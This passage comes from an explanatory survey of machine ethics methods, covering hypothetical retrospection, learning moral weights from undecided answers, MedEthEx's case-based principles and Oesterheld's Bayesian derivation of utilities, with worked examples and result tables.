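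Kolker and colleagues tested the program on an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before a test and searches the library for something to read. Its records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending the book would use their data for a purpose they did not agree to, with a 5 per cent chance that they find out. If the library recommends it, there is a 60 per cent chance that she uses it, which would raise her chance of passing from 30 to 70 per cent. Her chance of passing is therefore 54 per cent with a recommendation and 30 per cent without.

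The researchers tried five sets of values:

| What counts | Recommend | Don't recommend | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |
| Others finding out, −1, in a higher class than passing, +1 | −0.05 in the higher class | 0 in the higher class | Don't recommend |
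| Passing, +1, and a rule against misusing data | Certain to break the rule | Keeps the rule | Don't recommend |

In the fifth setting, every action can be criticized. Every outcome of recommending breaks the rule, so all the arguments for it fail. The argument for not recommending succeeds unless the student fails the test, which has a probability of 0.7. The program therefore selects not recommending, because only that action can lead to an acceptable outcome, with probability 0.3.

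In the first three settings, the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility. Apart from ties, it always will when there is only one class and no other moral theory. No argument can fail against an alternative with worse prospects, so the action with the best prospects is safe from criticism. Every other action has at least one outcome that compares badly with an outcome of the best one. People may find this a natural way to explain the decision, but the procedure still requires the same numbers within each class. In the third setting, the choice would change if the utility of others finding out rose above −4.8.

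### Small chances of the worst outcomes

Classes remove the need for an exact utility in the fourth setting, but they let any chance of a higher-class harm outweigh everything in the lower class. The program would still not recommend the book if the chance of others finding out were one in a billion instead of 5 per cent and the book would help a million students instead of one. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that giving up a lifetime supply of apples for a tiny chance of a holiday is much harder to justify than giving up one apple for an even chance.

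If deaths belong to the highest class, nearly every decision will depend on them, because few actions have exactly the same risk of death. Mr. Smith's robot could never encourage him to go outdoors if staying in were safer by one chance in ten million, however much the walk would improve his mood. The designer no longer needs exact utilities, but the robot needs extremely precise probabilities, which are often just as hard to find. The 2023 program also accepts verbal estimates such as "probable", which it reads as 75 per cent, plus or minus 12 percentage points. Such estimates are too rough to show which of two actions carries the smaller risk of death.

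A designer might tell the robot to ignore risks below some limit. Kolker and colleagues discuss this idea for rules that forbid certain actions, and note that the right limit is open to debate. If the limit rises with an action's benefits, the rule starts to turn back into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. If the limit is fixed, the robot could take a thousand risks that each fall just below it.

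The 2025 paper extends hypothetical retrospection from single choices to plans with many steps. The designer ranks moral theories instead of classes of utility, and may rank several equally. In the test case, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it. His next delivery is 200 minutes away, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. Carla's chance would be 10 per cent if he took hers.

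One theory counts only Hal's well-being and another counts only Carla's. The program gives each plan a score that adds up the successful objections to its outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is, and chooses the plan with the lowest score:

| Ranking | Plan chosen | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal the insulin | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
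| Hal above Carla | Steal the insulin | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Carla above Hal | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steal the insulin | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |

If Carla ranks above Hal, he has to wait, because the program permits no risk to her. His chance of surviving twenty intervals without insulin is about one in 90 million. Both strict rankings have an objection score of 0 although they lead to opposite plans, so a low score may mean only that the ranking rules out every objection.

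With equal ranks, the program can weigh Hal's risk against Carla's. A utilitarian sum also favours stealing (−10.03) over waiting (−10.21). The researchers expect the program's time and memory needs to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. They recommend it for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

### Letting people say that they can't decide

Methods that learn from comparisons can also accept answers other than a definite choice. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forcing people to choose when they are torn distorts the weights a program learns. They therefore tested what happens if people can say they are undecided.

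An answer of "I can't decide" can be more informative than a choice. Suppose Dora compares a patient who would gain ten more years of life with another who has two more dependents. If she picks the first, we learn that two dependents are worth less than ten years to her, but they might be worth one year or nine. If she can't decide, they are probably worth about ten.

Flanigan and Si again simulated people whose weights were known, and compared three kinds of program, each of which chose its own questions. The first received forced choices from people who answered exactly as the program assumed, the second discarded undecided answers, and the third used them. The researchers measured the total difference between the learned and true weights, which can range from 0 to 2.

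| At a moderate level of indecision | Error after 100 questions | Average loss of utility after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choices | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Undecided answers thrown away | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| Undecided answers used | 0.014 | 0.03% |

The program that used undecided answers reduced its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, few enough to ask a real person. Discarding those answers worked worst because the remaining ones are a biased sample, and asking more questions may never correct that bias. Forcing people to choose worked best only when they were undecided about nearly everything.

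These simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding. They also think the advantage might be smaller if the program could not choose its questions. Participants in an earlier kidney experiment used the option often, so it does appeal to people.

### When to ask a person

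Undecided answers can also show when a machine should leave a decision to somebody else. A machine can safely pick either option if the people affected are indifferent, but conflict is a reason to ask them. It is therefore useful to have people report indifference and conflict separately, even though doing so made almost no difference to how fast Flanigan and Si's program learned.

Disagreement between moral principles is another possible signal, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could respond to it by hesitating and asking humans what they think is right. All three principles they test permit throwing the switch in the trolley case and throwing the biggest person overboard in the boat case. The principles differ only on the lie, which the principle of double effect forbids and the other two permit. So a robot following this suggestion would ask Mr. Smith's carers before lying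 to him.

A program that works with ranges of utilities could consult people when the largest regret is above its tolerance and no further question is likely to reduce it. In the exercise example, it would tell the carers that the exercise programme is better if a lie lowers utility by less than 3 and worse if it lowers utility by more. That is easier for them to consider than a recommendation alone.

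Handing a decision to the carers avoids putting an arbitrary number in the machine, but they may have no better way to weigh the options. They can add authority and knowledge of Mr. Smith that nobody entered into the model. Asking them also takes time, and a robot that recalculates its next move every half second cannot consult anyone before a collision. Even when a machine can wait for an answer, it still has to choose what to do in the meantime.

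### Principles learned from cases

MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues' adviser on refusals of treatment, learns from verdicts on cases, so nobody has to say how much one duty weighs against another. In its four training cases, the verdict was either to accept the refusal or to try again to change the patient's mind:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm from refusing | Benefit lost | Is the decision fully autonomous? | Verdict |
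|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Severe | Significant | Yes | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours | None | Some | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he denies that he has cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is depressed | None | Significant | No | Try again |

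From these cases, the system learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would either cause any harm or lose a significant benefit.

Anderson and colleagues state that fixed weights on the duties could not express how the duties relate. Two of the training cases prove this for their grades. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be positive weights on preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In the antibiotic case, trying again is 4 grades better on each of the first two duties and accepting is 3 grades better on autonomy, so the verdict requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*. In the chemotherapy case, the options differ by 2 grades on each duty, and the verdict requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*. Doubling this gives 4*h* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Combined with the first inequality, it implies 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible.

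The proof depends on treating the grades as evenly spaced. Without that assumption, a weighted sum can fit all four verdicts if accepting a fully autonomous refusal gets a much larger bonus than accepting a partly autonomous one. For example, bonuses of 13 and 3 would work with weights of 2 on harm and 1 on benefit, but MedEthEx's achievement is that nobody has to find such numbers.

The program still needs its user to grade each duty. The virus and facial growth cases have the same grades for harm and autonomy. They differ only in whether the lost benefit is "some" or "significant", yet the program reaches opposite verdicts. A doctor unsure which word applies has much the same problem as a designer unsure about a utility. The program asks questions to help with the grading, but ethicists decided how the answers translate into grades.

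The method is also limited to choosing between two actions towards one patient, so it never has to compare benefits to different people. Anderson and colleagues expect an advisory system to hand its user the cases on which ethicists disagree.

### Deriving utilities from a theory

Oesterheld takes the opposite approach and tries to define every utility exactly without anyone entering or eliciting it. He starts with a purely physical description of a world, modeled as a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a set of cells, such as the squares of a grid, whose states change step by step according to a fixed rule. The description does not specify which patterns of cells are agents or what they want.

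His method asks, of any pattern, what somebody would have been trying to achieve by choosing it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the probability that a utility function *u* was the goal:

P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) × P(u) / P(pattern)

P(pattern | u) is high if the pattern is unusually good at achieving *u*. P(u) is the plausibility of that goal before considering the pattern. The pattern's welfare is the sum of all possible utility functions, each multiplied by its probability given the pattern. Total welfare is the sum of this welfare over every pattern that ever exists. For patterns that don't seem to pursue anything, only a utility function that is the same in every outcome should have a high probability, so these patterns should not affect decisions.

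Suppose a pattern moves towards light, and the only two hypotheses are that it wants light and that it wants nothing. Someone who wanted light would choose this pattern with probability 0.001, and someone with no goal would choose it with probability 0.00001. Given this evidence, a prior probability of 0.1 that the pattern wants light rises to 0.92, and a prior of 0.01 rises to 0.50. If light is worth 1 and darkness 0, lowering the prior from 0.1 to 0.01 nearly halves how much the pattern's access to light counts in the total.

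Oesterheld accepts that these starting probabilities are ultimately subjective. He suggests a standard formula that favours goals with shorter descriptions in some programming language, but somebody has to choose the language. P(pattern | u) depends on what a rational agent would choose, which decision theorists dispute. A pattern that fails to reach the light might be a poor seeker of light or a good seeker of darkness, and the interpretation depends on how much incompetence the theory allows. Oesterheld also sets aside the comparison of utilities between individuals, hoping that deriving everyone's utilities by the same method is fair enough.

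No computer could carry out the full calculation, because it covers every possible utility function and uses a measure of simplicity that no program can compute. The sums may also be infinite or depend on the order of addition. Applying the method to the real world would require complete information about every particle and a translation from cellular automata into physics.

Oesterheld presents the formula as a first step towards a precise statement of preference utilitarianism, not as something a machine could use today. Even as a theory, it is hard to test because nobody has found a way to approximate the calculation. For example, he worries that vast numbers of trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, but nobody can check this without such an approximation.
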